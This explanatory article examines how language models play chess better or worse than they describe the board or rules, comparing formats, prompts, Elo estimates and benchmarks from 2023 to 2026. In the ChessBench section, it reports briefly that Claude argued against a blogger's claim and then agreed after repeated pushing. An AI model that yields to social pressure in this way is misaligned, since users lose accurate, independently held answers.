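# Skills that language models use but do not report, with chess as the main case

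## What it means for a model to use knowledge it does not report

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A model may continue a chess game with sound moves but put the pieces on the wrong squares when asked where they are. It may also complete a sentence with the right name but fail to give that name when asked a question. Each of these is a dissociation, a case in which one test shows knowledge and another test, meant to measure the same knowledge, does not.

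Chess is convenient for studying dissociations because much of it can be checked. The rules determine which piece is on each square and which moves are legal, and a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can grade the moves.

### Next-token prediction

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. To produce text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

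The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication. For a string of n tokens,

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, start from this product and observe that a model thereby defines a probability for every possible text. Since a product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny, researchers usually add up the logarithms instead.

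A chess move is given to the model as a short string, and where the string ends can matter. Nicholas Carlini's *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) describes a game in which one of his coworkers castled kingside against the model, a move written O-O. The model added "-O" to the coworker's move instead of making its own, which turned it into O-O-O, castling queenside. Carlini had left no space after the move, and adding one fixed the problem.

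A model trained to predict the next token plays good moves to the extent that they are the likely continuation of the text, because its training objective does not refer to winning. When Carlini gave the model a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, it brought out Black's king too, a terrible move that people do play in answer to the joke.

### Completion models and chat models

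Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. This produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or another question, since lists of questions are also a common kind of text. Further training on conversations and instructions turns it into a chat model, which treats its input as a message to answer. A completion model therefore continues a bare list of chess moves, while a chat model treats the list as part of a request.

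The line between completion models and instruction-tuned models is not sharp. In November 2024, Willison (2024) described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as OpenAI's last remaining completion model, but Carlini, who tested its chess, calls it instruction-tuned, meaning that it had already had some training in following instructions. Its chess is therefore evidence about what a model can do through a completion interface, and only indirect evidence about what pre-training alone produces.

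### Move lists, positions and ratings

Chess players name squares by a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8. They name pieces by initials (N is the knight, K the king) and give pawns no initial. In "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" each side advances the pawn in front of its king two squares, and White then moves a knight to f3. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), from the newsgroup rec.games.chess, defines Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard file format for such records. A PGN file lists labelled facts about the game, such as the players, the date and the result, followed by the moves.

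Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, records a position instead of a game. After the three moves above, the FEN is

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits give the number of empty squares, so "5N2" means five empty squares, a white knight and two empty squares. The rest gives the side to move (b, for Black), the castling rights, the square where an en passant capture is possible (here none), the number of moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move.

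Every legal move list leads to exactly one position, as *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) notes, so a program can always turn PGN into FEN. It cannot recover the game from the FEN, because different games can reach the same position. FEN shows the position directly. Recovering a middlegame position from PGN requires replaying the moves, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built on ten million games, the model receives each move but never the resulting board, much like a person playing blindfold.

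Playing strength usually appears as an Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula predicts for A an average score per game of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts one and a draw a half. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. Only differences enter the formula, so a rating means something only relative to the pool of players in which it arose: 1800 on one website need not match 1800 on another or in a national federation.

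Puzzles have ratings too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used puzzles rated from 400 to 2,800 on the chess site Lichess. They caution that these ratings estimate difficulty for human solvers, not a language model's playing rating.

### One position, several questions

Suppose a model has to continue "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". It is Black's turn, and White's knight attacks the pawn on e5. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, assuming that each move splits into two tokens.

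| Move | First token | Second token, given the first | String probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nc6 | N: 0.80 | c6: 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Nf6 | N: 0.80 | f6: 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Nd7 | N: 0.80 | d7: 0.001 | 0.0008 |

Nc6 defends the pawn, and Nf6 counterattacks White's pawn on e4. Nd7 is illegal because Black's own pawn occupies d7. Software that always picks the most likely token will play Nc6, while software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will play it six times in ten.

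The illegal move is 750 times less probable than Nc6, but this ratio alone does not show that the model has learned the rules. Moving the king to e7 is legal here, yet a good model of master games would also make it very improbable, because masters do not play it. A move's string probability can be low because the move is illegal, bad or unusual.

One could also ask the model about the same position. The rules of chess determine where the pieces are (White's knight is on f3, the two pawns are on e4 and e5, and everything else is at home) and which moves are legal (there are 29), so a short program can check those answers. The rules do not determine the answers to "Why Nc6?" or "How strong a player are you?" "It defends the pawn" is true of Nc6 whether or not defending the pawn had anything to do with the 0.60, and a claimed rating has to be checked against a record of games.

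### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Reports that a model can do something in one setting and not in another often mix three kinds of comparison.

In the simplest case, both tests ask for a move and only the format changes, such as from a move list to a FEN or from a bare game record to a chat request. The model describes nothing in either test. The format can still affect the results considerably. Carlini's model did only about half as well on positions reached by an absurd sequence of moves as on the same positions reached by a natural one. Lesort and colleagues build on earlier findings that results depend on the notation and the structure of the prompt, and they use software to search for better prompts without changing the model.

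Their baseline figures, from before any such search, also show how formatting errors can be counted as chess errors. The prompt listed every legal move and asked for one of them in a fixed machine-readable form. Even so, 9.0% of the answers from Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, a Meta model, were counted as illegal, and Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can cause such errors. Another system, Jev 1.13, had an illegal-move rate of zero because it works by choosing from the list of legal moves, but it solved 7% of the puzzles, compared with 32% for Muse Spark.

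A second kind of comparison is between a model's moves and its descriptions of the board or the rules. *ChessQA* (2025) gives the model a starting position and a series of moves and asks for the exact FEN that results. *ChessArena* (2025) gives it a FEN and a square and asks which piece is there and where it can move. A model that chose good moves but failed these questions about the same positions would be using information about the board that it could not state.

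The last kind compares a move with the model's explanation of it or with the model's judgement of its own ability. Here the question is about the model rather than about chess. Hongler and Emil give an example from outside chess. A prompt repeats the word "elephant" five times, then asks the model to ignore everything before and say what it would answer if asked to name five random animals. A model that could answer correctly would give the same distribution of animals whichever words came first. According to Hongler and Emil, the distribution shifts, so the model fails to predict what it would have said without the repeated word.

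Only comparisons of a model's moves with its descriptions, explanations or self-assessments compare behaviour with verbal report. Even these comparisons can involve a change of format. Suppose a researcher gets moves from a model by giving it a bare game record, then asks it about the board in a chat window. The notation, the kind of prompt and the thing requested have all changed, and any of these changes could cause a poor answer.

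### Implicit and explicit knowledge

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap more exact with two definitions. The paper studies cross-entropy games, which are text games that score a player using the probabilities a model assigns to certain strings. It defines a model's implicit knowledge as whatever an algorithm can work out from the model's probabilities with a fixed amount of computation, and its explicit knowledge as the questions and tasks it reliably solves by generating a continuation. Explicit knowledge is part of implicit knowledge, since generating text is one way of using the probabilities.

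The simplest example of the gap between what a model uses and what it reports is the probability of a string. A program can read this probability directly, but the model generally cannot state the correct value when asked. Repeated sampling is not a practical substitute, because a string with probability P appears about once in 1/P samples. At the invented probability given above, Nd7 would appear about once in 1,250 samples. A particular game of 80 single moves, each with probability one half, would appear about once in 10²⁴.

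Comparing probabilities can also extract a model's judgement without asking for it. Hongler and colleagues suggest measuring a statement's log probability after the words "The following statement is true" and subtracting its log probability after "The following statement is false". The statement could be "Black's knight can move to d7", for example.

For a model without training in answering questions, explicit knowledge is, in their words, "ill-defined or poorly representative" of what the model has learned. Its task is to continue text, so a continuation that ignores the question is not a wrong answer. Its probabilities are still well defined. Some apparent dissociations between using knowledge and reporting it therefore disappear. If a completion model continues a chess game well but rambles when questioned, the rambling may only show that it is bad at answering questions, not that it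 lacks explicit knowledge of chess. Explicit knowledge is not stable in chat models either. It varies with how the software picks tokens, and further training can teach a model to refuse a question that its earlier version would have answered.

Both definitions need to be more precise before they apply to chess. The definition of explicit knowledge is too broad because a move is a generated continuation, so good play would count as explicit knowledge. To compare a model's play with what it reports, we need to limit explicit knowledge to what the model states when asked.

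The definition of implicit knowledge also includes too much. Hongler and Emil's earlier version had no budget, so any model that can tell legal moves from illegal ones would have implicit knowledge of perfect chess, since a program could in principle use the model to search every possible game. A budget rules out that search but still allows a program that brings its own chess skill and hardly consults the model. The skill can be credited to the model only when the procedure is simple and contains no chess skill of its own, as when it compares the probabilities the model assigns to two moves.

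Researchers explain the gaps between how models play chess and what they say about it in three main ways. The first is that models have skill that shows in their moves but that ordinary questioning misses. The second is that the skill is overrated and models talk about chess better than they play it, since they recite the rules fluently and then break them. The third is that the gap comes from the testing, because a request for a move and a question about the board differ in format and difficulty as well as in what they are meant to measure. Linguists have a similar dispute over whether to ask a model if a sentence is grammatical or to measure the probability it assigns to the sentence.

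## The case that models play chess better than they talk about it

People who believe that language models have hidden chess skill argue that a model learns most of its chess from game records, so the skill shows when the model has a game record to continue. A conversation about chess is a different kind of text, and a model can be bad at it while having most of the skill it needs to play. Someone who asks a chatbot for a game and gets an illegal move by move 8 will probably conclude that the model cannot play, but they think this conclusion is premature.

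### ChatGPT with and without the full game

A chess player made this argument on the forum LessWrong in 2023, using games against ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. In some games the player talked to ChatGPT conversationally. In others the player opened with a special prompt and then included the record of the game so far in every message.

Some of the games were against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, at the weakened settings on the site Lichess. In ordinary conversation, ChatGPT could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 against the player, who used an unconventional opening, or by move 14 against Stockfish's weakest setting. When given the full record of the game, it checkmated that setting in 22 moves. Against the second-weakest setting, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Against the third, it tried to move a rook through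 its own pawn on move 20. The player estimated that ChatGPT played at about 1000 Elo and made legal moves for 20 to 30 moves.

The player's favourite evidence was a game with a bizarre opening, chosen to take ChatGPT away from anything it might have memorised. ChatGPT played legally throughout and gave checkmate on move 19, with a mate that depended on at least six black pieces. The player thought this game alone disproved the idea that ChatGPT does not know the rules. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one game, and ChatGPT's attempt elsewhere to capture its own queen suggests that its grasp of the rules had limits. The GPT-3.5 comparison includes only four games with the full record and two conversational games without it, and the wording of the prompt also differed between the two groups. Still, the player published every GPT-3.5 game, and both conversational games broke down earlier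 than any of the other four.

One participant in the discussion had GPT-3.5 keep a FEN, a line of text that records the current position. It struggled to write a correct one from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7 and was making many by about move 13. The participant attributed this to GPT-3.5 not having seen many FENs in training. If ChatGPT's only trouble were losing track of the pieces, a written position should have helped more than a list of moves. The list worked better, even though it is less informative, because it was the more familiar format. This fits well with the view that the model has chess skill it does not report.

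Another player gave ChatGPT the whole move sequence on every turn, told it not to explain anything, and entered its moves in 19 half-hour games on Chess.com. ChatGPT reached a rating of 1402.

### gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text it is given. Slatton (2023) had recently tried to get GPT-4 to play chess using long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but it lost badly even to an engine that looked only one move ahead. He then gave the new model only a PGN game record, formatted to look like a grandmaster game. It beat Stockfish level 4 on Lichess, lost respectably to level 5 and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton estimated its strength at around 1800 Elo. Another tester in the same thread ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the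 model's 8,000 moves were legal.

These early ratings are rough. Slatton put the fourth setting at 1700, while the LessWrong player put the third at about 1050, and a single step on the scale is unlikely to account for a 650-point difference.

Slatton also noticed that, in the games it lost, the model could make a bad move and then predict the reply Stockfish used to exploit it. So one move later, when predicting for the other side, the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Slatton guessed that a small amount of search, in which a program tries out moves and looks at the replies, would raise the model's rating above 2000.

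Carlini suggests that predicting text should produce good moves because most games that people post online are good, so the likely next move is usually a good one, though he says he does not really know. He tested the model on Lichess puzzles, giving it the full record of the game each puzzle came from, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. The model solved a puzzle rated 2600 with a queen capture that looks like a blunder, but it missed a trivial one that needed only a pawn move.

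Carlini found that the model does half as well when an absurd sequence of moves leads to the position, and the same reasoning may explain why. Strange moves look like the work of weak players, so weak moves become the likely continuation. If that is right, the model could have played better than it did. Carlini's other explanation is that the strange sequence may disrupt whatever internal record of the board the model keeps, so that it no longer has the information it needs.

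Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, set out to reproduce the informal claims. On a budget of $100 he collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. Their opponents were a program that picks legal moves at random and Stockfish at settings that correspond to estimated ratings of 1300 to 2000. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct he wrote the header of an imaginary world championship game and added the moves so far. The chat models got an instruction to play as a grandmaster, followed by the moves in separate messages. His results against Stockfish were:

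| Model | Type, in Acher's description | Games | Games with an illegal move | Elo, if an illegal move loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | none |
| gpt-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | none |

Acher calculated each rating from the opponents' average rating and the model's score against them. Excluding games with illegal moves raises gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating from 1696 to 1743. The temperature setting, which controls how the software picks tokens, makes a larger difference. Counting all games, the rating was 1742 at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and 1519 at temperature 0.8, where it sometimes picks less probable ones. Acher settled on 1750, give or take 50, but warned that the ratings of weakened Stockfish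 are also estimates and depend on the version and the hardware.

The 16% figure makes the model look worse at following the rules than it was. Only 0.3% of its 23,066 moves against Stockfish were illegal, and in 53 of the 70 games with an illegal move, the "move" was all or the start of "1-0", the notation for a win by White. Nearly all of these came when the model was playing Black. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in 25. The other four were unclear. He regards the "1-0" as an accident of text completion, but also as an accurate evaluation of the position. The header he used already gave the result as 1-0, which probably made the model more likely to write it.

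Other errors came from promoting a pawn without naming the new piece or starting a written comment instead of a move. After Acher set aside the errors that simple software could repair, 1.4% of the games still had an illegal move, such as moving a pinned piece or jumping over another piece. That is about one illegal move in every few thousand, which is consistent with Carlini's report of a few thousand moves without an invalid one.

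In 99 games, Acher also replaced the championship details in the header with those of an ordinary tournament. The rating hardly changed (1752 against 1742, both at temperature 0), so the famous names had little effect. The table also shows that a completion interface is not enough by itself for a model to play well, since text-davinci-003, an older completion model, made an illegal move in all but one of its games.

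### GPT-4's moves and its descriptions

The results so far compare moves with other moves. Evidence that a model plays better than it describes the game must also include its descriptions, and there is much less evidence of this kind. In one example from the LessWrong player, GPT-4 chatted throughout the game and checkmated the player in 24 moves, but failed to recognise the checkmate, even when the player asked it what move to make next.

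In *A chess game against GPT-4* (Harth, 2023), Harth played White, and GPT-4 explained both sides' moves as the game went on. GPT-4's moves stayed legal until move 31, when it suggested three illegal king moves in a row in a position with only one legal move. Its explanations went wrong much earlier. When Harth asked for an evaluation after move 14, GPT-4 gave White a small advantage, but Stockfish put White ahead by the equivalent of about five pawns, a winning lead. After move 17, GPT-4 claimed to have kept the material level, although it was a piece down. From move 20 on, Harth judged most of its explanations to be wrong. Harth was mistaken about one of them. GPT-4 claimed to be pinning a knight to the rook on c1, and Harth objected that there was no rook there, but the game record shows one.

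GPT-4's explanations went wrong ten or more moves before its moves became illegal, but this comparison holds the explanations to a stricter standard, since they had to be true and the moves only had to be legal. Judged by quality, the moves also went wrong early, because GPT-4 had already blundered a piece by the time Harth asked for the evaluation.

Other players disagreed about how well GPT-4 played. In the replies to Harth, a user called GoteNoSente estimated its rating at around 1400 with the right prompt and found it "much weaker at commenting than at playing". Hailey Collet ran hundreds of automated games, and only about one in 40 reached the end, or about one in ten when her program supplied a list of legal moves after a failed attempt. GoteNoSente never had to abandon a game, perhaps partly because they checked on every turn that the model repeated the game correctly, and asked again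 when it did not.

The most direct test appears in the same replies. Caleb Parikh and a user called reallyeli gave GPT-4 the first six moves of Harth's game and asked it to describe every legal next move. GPT-4 began by drawing the board as rows of letters, with capitals for White and lowercase for Black.

The drawing has seven columns instead of eight. Black has three knights, three bishops, nine pawns and no king, and two of the pawns are on Black's own back row, where a black pawn can never stand. Harth noted that the drawing was still much better than random, with many pieces in the right place if one counts from the left. Counted that way, 37 of the 56 squares are correct, but a drawing of the starting position would have had 36 correct.

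A better measure is how many of the twelve pieces that had left their starting squares are drawn in the right place. Six are, including White's knight on b5 and Black's knights on a6 and f6. So GPT-4 had used the moves, but the six correct squares are all written in the move list, and copying them takes little understanding of the position. Black's castling appears in the list only as O-O, and the drawing misplaces both the king and the rook.

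GPT-4's list of legal moves was also partly right, but it described some moves inaccurately, for example calling a move a capture when it was not. On a second attempt it skipped the drawing and listed some, but not all, of the legal moves. When asked for the rest, it apologised and added a few more, some of them illegal.

This is the closest these early tests come to comparing behaviour with report. In Harth's game, GPT-4 played 24 more legal moves from the same position, yet here it could not draw the board. But the evidence is one position and two answers. Nobody asked for a move in the conversation that produced the drawing, and Harth's game took place in a different chat with a different kind of request. Drawing a board is also harder in one way, because all 64 squares must be right, whereas a legal move may depend on only a few.

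### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight returned to the puzzle of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a wider set of models, running 13 of them against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Rauno, who summarised the results on a forum, describes a huge difference between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and all the others. *Apparently, LLMs are really bad at playing chess* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that a small model, llama-3.2-3b, lost all 50 of its games. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) treats the failures as expected and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the one surprise.

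Dynomight offered four possible explanations. Large models might learn chess in pre-training and then lose it when developers train them to follow instructions. OpenAI might have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games. The models' internal designs might differ in some way that matters. Different kinds of training data might also compete.

Models from other developers were evidence against the first explanation, because the gap between their versions before and after chat training was much smaller. A reader replying to Rauno objected to that comparison because Dynomight had prompted the untuned models with instructions, which is not how one normally uses a model that only continues text. They might have been failing at the format as well.

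About a week later, Dynomight ran a second round of experiments that looked at the format directly, which Willison (2024) describes in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. A chat model begins a new message when it answers, whereas a completion model writes its move directly after the last one. Dynomight found that something about this difference makes the chat model's moves much worse.

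Dynomight then tried to undo the damage in GPT-4o, a chat model, without changing the format. Two additions to the prompt helped most. Just three examples, each pairing an input with the expected move, gave a large boost. The other addition was an instruction to repeat the entire game before adding a move. With careful prompting, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Three examples cannot teach a model to play chess, so most of the skill that appeared must have been in GPT-4o already. This is the best evidence in Dynomight's work for the hidden-skill view, because it compares one model under different prompts, whereas Slatton and Acher compared different models. It also shows that chat training had not erased GPT-4o's chess skill.

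The reason repeating the game helps is less clear. Willison describes it as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board. Repetition also puts GPT-4o back in the position of a completion model, because the text just before its move is a game record it has written itself. But it gives the model more computation too, because the model runs once for every token it writes. GPT-4o's improvement is consistent with either the format or the extra computation being the cause.

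Like most of the evidence for this view, Dynomight's experiments compare moves with other moves rather than with what the model says about the board. They show that a model can play much better than its moves in an ordinary chat suggest. They don't show whether GPT-4o, when playing at its best, could also have said where the pieces were.

### Game data, chat training and the rumour of an engine

The simplest rival explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess skill is that OpenAI trained it on an unusual amount of good chess. OpenAI's December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Willison quotes, gives this some support. It says that GPT-4's pre-training data included games in PGN and that OpenAI kept only games with players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this explains why, as of November 2024, no other company's models had shown any talent for chess.

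The passage that gives the cutoff of 1800 is about GPT-4 and does not describe what went into gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it does not show that the cutoff explains the rating of about 1800 that people gave that model. The two numbers also come from different rating pools, the cutoff from human players and the model's rating from weakened engines.

Data selection probably explains part of the difference between companies, but less of the difference between formats. GPT-4 had the selected games in its training data and was still rated only about 1300 in Acher's chat tests. GPT-4o played better after Dynomight improved the prompt, although its training data had not changed. Good data can give a model the skill, but whether the model uses it also depends on the prompt.

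Acher favours chat training as the explanation for GPT-4's poor chess results, which he calls the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined problem. The evidence is weaker than that, because comparing GPT-4 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cannot isolate the effect of chat training. As Acher himself acknowledges, nobody outside OpenAI knows how the two models' training data differed.

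*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) compares gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, on positions from several hundred to several thousand games. Among prompts that almost always produced a move, legal or not, the chat model made illegal moves about 5% to just over 25% of the time, depending on the prompt. The completion model did so at most about 0.25% of the time. Further training on chess did not close this gap.

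For legal moves, the study measured how much worse each position became, according to Stockfish, when the model moved instead of Stockfish. But with the best prompts, the chat model's average loss was statistically indistinguishable from the completion model's. So chat training or the chat format had mainly damaged the chat model's ability to stay within the rules, and much less its sense of which moves are good. The comparison favours the chat model, though, because it could only include positions in which every version had made a legal move, and those tend to be easier.

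The third rival explanation is that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did not play the chess itself. In the Hacker News discussion of *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the user scott_w suspected that the model had learned to recognise a chess game and pass it to a chess engine. Another user, swiftcoder, thought OpenAI might have decided that chess was a benchmark worth winning and given it special treatment in this one model. The evidence offered, also cited in the replies to Slatton, was that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations. But a test in a public repository does not show that OpenAI connected an engine to the model.

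The games are strong evidence that a chess engine did not choose the moves. An engine sees only the position, so its performance would not drop by half when a strange series of moves led there. It also would not miss Carlini's trivial puzzle, move a pinned piece, or respond to a joke opening by playing the same one. An engine weakened to look human would have to imitate the habits of a text predictor very closely to produce these games.

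The strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can be explained without assuming that it uses a chess engine. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, ChessLLM, on chess positions in FEN, each paired with its best move, and report a rating of 1788. They call this professional level, which overstates it, but the rating is close to Acher's estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Their method differs from learning to continue PGN records, so the result shows only that a language model can reach this level through training on chess data.

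The milder form of the rumour, that OpenAI deliberately gave the model extra chess training, may be true. If so, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a poor guide to what language models learn from ordinary text, but this would not weaken the claim that the model has a skill that only some prompts bring out.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate work before answering. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did best in a test of several models against an opponent that moved at random, winning 47% of its games. Most of the others drew most of their games. Leading reasoning models were still making illegal moves and simple blunders in an August 2025 exhibition run by the data-science platform Kaggle.

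*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to more than 50 models. Each model plays against an opponent that moves at random and has to follow instructions over a long interaction. The benchmark records several measures, including wins and losses, the quality of the moves and whether they were legal.

A random opponent is so weak that the results depend largely on whether a model can get through the game. In the 45 games that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played against a random mover without making an illegal move in Acher's tests, it won 44 and drew one. GPT-4 scored 58.5 out of 59 in such games, but it made an illegal move in 26 others. Even a model that plays better than GPT-4 did could rank low on a test like this if it kept breaking the rules or the required format. Kolasani and colleagues describe *LLM CHESS* as a test of reasoning and instruction-following,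 which is a fair description.

Some forum users raise another objection to random opponents, which is that if a model predicts what would happen next in a game, it is more likely to make senseless moves when its opponent does. This follows naturally from Carlini's account of how models play, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's near-perfect score suggests that the effect is small, at least in that model.

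*LLM CHESS* compares different models but does not compare the same model's play in a chat with its play from a bare game record, so it cannot show whether the gap between formats persists. The 2026 puzzle tests by Lesort and colleagues have the same limitation, but they suggest that some recent models still have trouble answering in the required form.

The gap may shrink with reasoning models, which can write out the game again before they move, as Dynomight had to tell GPT-4o to do. A reasoning model can also write down the position and work from that, but then its play depends on its description of the board. A model that draws a board with no black king and chooses its move from the drawing will play as badly as it describes the board, even if it would have found a good move by continuing the game.

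## The case that models state the rules and then break them

Sceptics about language models' chess point to the opposite failure, in which a model states rules that it doesn't follow. A chatbot can explain how every piece moves, and a few minutes later it may castle through check or capture with a piece that is pinned to its king. The sceptics conclude that explaining the rules is easier than following them. A model can explain the rules by reproducing sentences that appear in nearly identical form thousands of times in chess lessons, but to follow them it has to apply them to a position that may never have occurred before.

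### Marcus's argument from illegal moves

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that models state the rules and then break them. He asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, and it correctly said no, adding that only the knight can jump. A reader had sent him a game in which ChatGPT made a queen jump over a knight.

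Marcus blames the lack of a world model, which he defines as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in the world. Every conventional chess program has one in the form of a record of which piece is on which square, which it updates after each move. Alan Turing included one in the chess program he wrote in 1949. Developers of language models don't build in a world model. They hope that training will produce one, but Marcus argues that it does not.

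Marcus's argument depends on how quickly chess games diverge. White has 20 possible first moves, only a handful of them common, so in the opening a model can manage by choosing the most frequent reply in its training data. By the middlegame there are billions of possible positions, and only a few of them can have appeared in that data. This doesn't affect a program that tracks the board, but a model that relies on common continuations should start making illegal moves at about this point, which is where Marcus says they appear.

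Marcus asked Acher, whose 2023 experiments had used older OpenAI models, to try the reasoning model o3. It tried to capture a knight with a pinned pawn, and Acher got it to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus wrote in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that Acher had found it still struggling to follow the rules. Because Acher was trying to provoke the failure, these games show that it happens but not how common it is. Most games in Kaggle's exhibition that month ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, according to *The Spectator*'s chess column, though its writer thought the play was woeful.

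The example of the queen and the knight also has two possible explanations. ChatGPT may have lost track of the knight, in which case it made a mistake about the position and may still have understood that queens cannot jump. Or it may have had the knight on the right square and jumped over it anyway, in which case it failed to apply a rule that it could state. Marcus's theory covers both, because he thinks that ChatGPT has no proper model of either the board or the rules. But only the second would be a case of stating a rule and then breaking it. Asking ChatGPT where the knight was, just before the move, would have helped to tell them apart.

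In a note at the end of his essay, Marcus cites work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that partly supports the opposing view. They argue that language models encode simple statements faithfully but do not decode them faithfully, which is close to what believers in hidden skill say about chess. Marcus suspects that the encoding also fails when the statements are numerous or complex, but he calls this an intuition.

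### How often newer models break the rules

ChessBench, a benchmark of how well language models play, reports rates rather than individual examples. Its 2026 figures appear in a summary, *ChessBench* (2026), that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for a blog at York University, so the scores are second-hand. The summary's commentary deserves little weight, because *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that Claude first argued against the blogger's claim and agreed after repeated pushing.

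The relevant score is coherence, which ChessBench defines as

coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move).

Neither factor can exceed one, so the share of games with no illegal move is at least as large as the coherence score. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude's summary says that "the best model" forfeits up to 8.5% of its games, but it had just named a different model as the best. The top-rated player on ChessBench was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose coherence score of 0.810 means that at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Both percentages are upper limits, so the actual number of forfeited games may be lower.

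ChessBenchLLM, a leaderboard with a similar name, records how many of each model's moves were legal at the first attempt. The table shows its figures alongside ChessBench's for four models. The last column includes only settings with reasoning turned on and at least ten games.

| Model | Coherence on ChessBench | Games with an illegal move, at most | Moves legal at first attempt on ChessBenchLLM |
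| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 96.8–98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.810 | 19.0% | 99.5–99.7% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 99.2% |

A small error rate per move adds up over a game, which can make the last two columns seem to disagree. If 99.2% of a model's moves are legal and its slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 40 moves is 1 − 0.992⁴⁰, or about 27%. At 99.5% it is 18%. These are close to ChessBench's limits for o3 and Gemini. So a defender who says o3 follows the rules 99% of the time and a sceptic who says it breaks them in a quarter of its games can both be right. GPT-5.5 does not fit this explanation, because its error rate per move would put an illegal move in more than half of its games, about five times ChessBench's limit.

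Illegal moves on ChessBenchLLM cannot come from losing track of the game, because the model receives the FEN, a drawing of the board and the full list of moves at every turn. This counts against the idea that memory of the board is the whole problem, but it fits the more general claim that models fail to apply rules they can recite.

The main evidence in Claude's summary is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Claude concludes that working out which moves are legal is a major point of failure. That may be right, but Opus still chose illegal moves more than a quarter of the time with the list. Copying a move from a list takes no knowledge of the board, so those errors must have another cause, perhaps the required format. The 8% is also hard to reconcile with ChessBenchLLM, where every version of Claude Opus chose a legal move at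 the first attempt at least 85% of the time.

The two projects also give different ratings for playing strength. ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 1149, which Claude's summary calls novice level. ChessBenchLLM rates it at 2037 with medium reasoning, after 60 games. The two scales may differ, but ChessBenchLLM ties its ratings to those of engines trained to play like people of a given strength. The engine that imitates players rated 1900 has a rating of 1816. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 with high reasoning effort, and 99.5% of its moves were legal. On this evidence, the best current models play at the level of a decent club player but occasionally attempt illegal moves.

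People who know the rules of chess evidently still make illegal moves, since the international federation has a rule, which ChessBenchLLM also uses, that a second one forfeits the game. Claude's summary therefore overstates the contrast with models when it says that people never make such moves once they know the rules. Still, a person who can see the board rarely makes an illegal move as often as one game in five.

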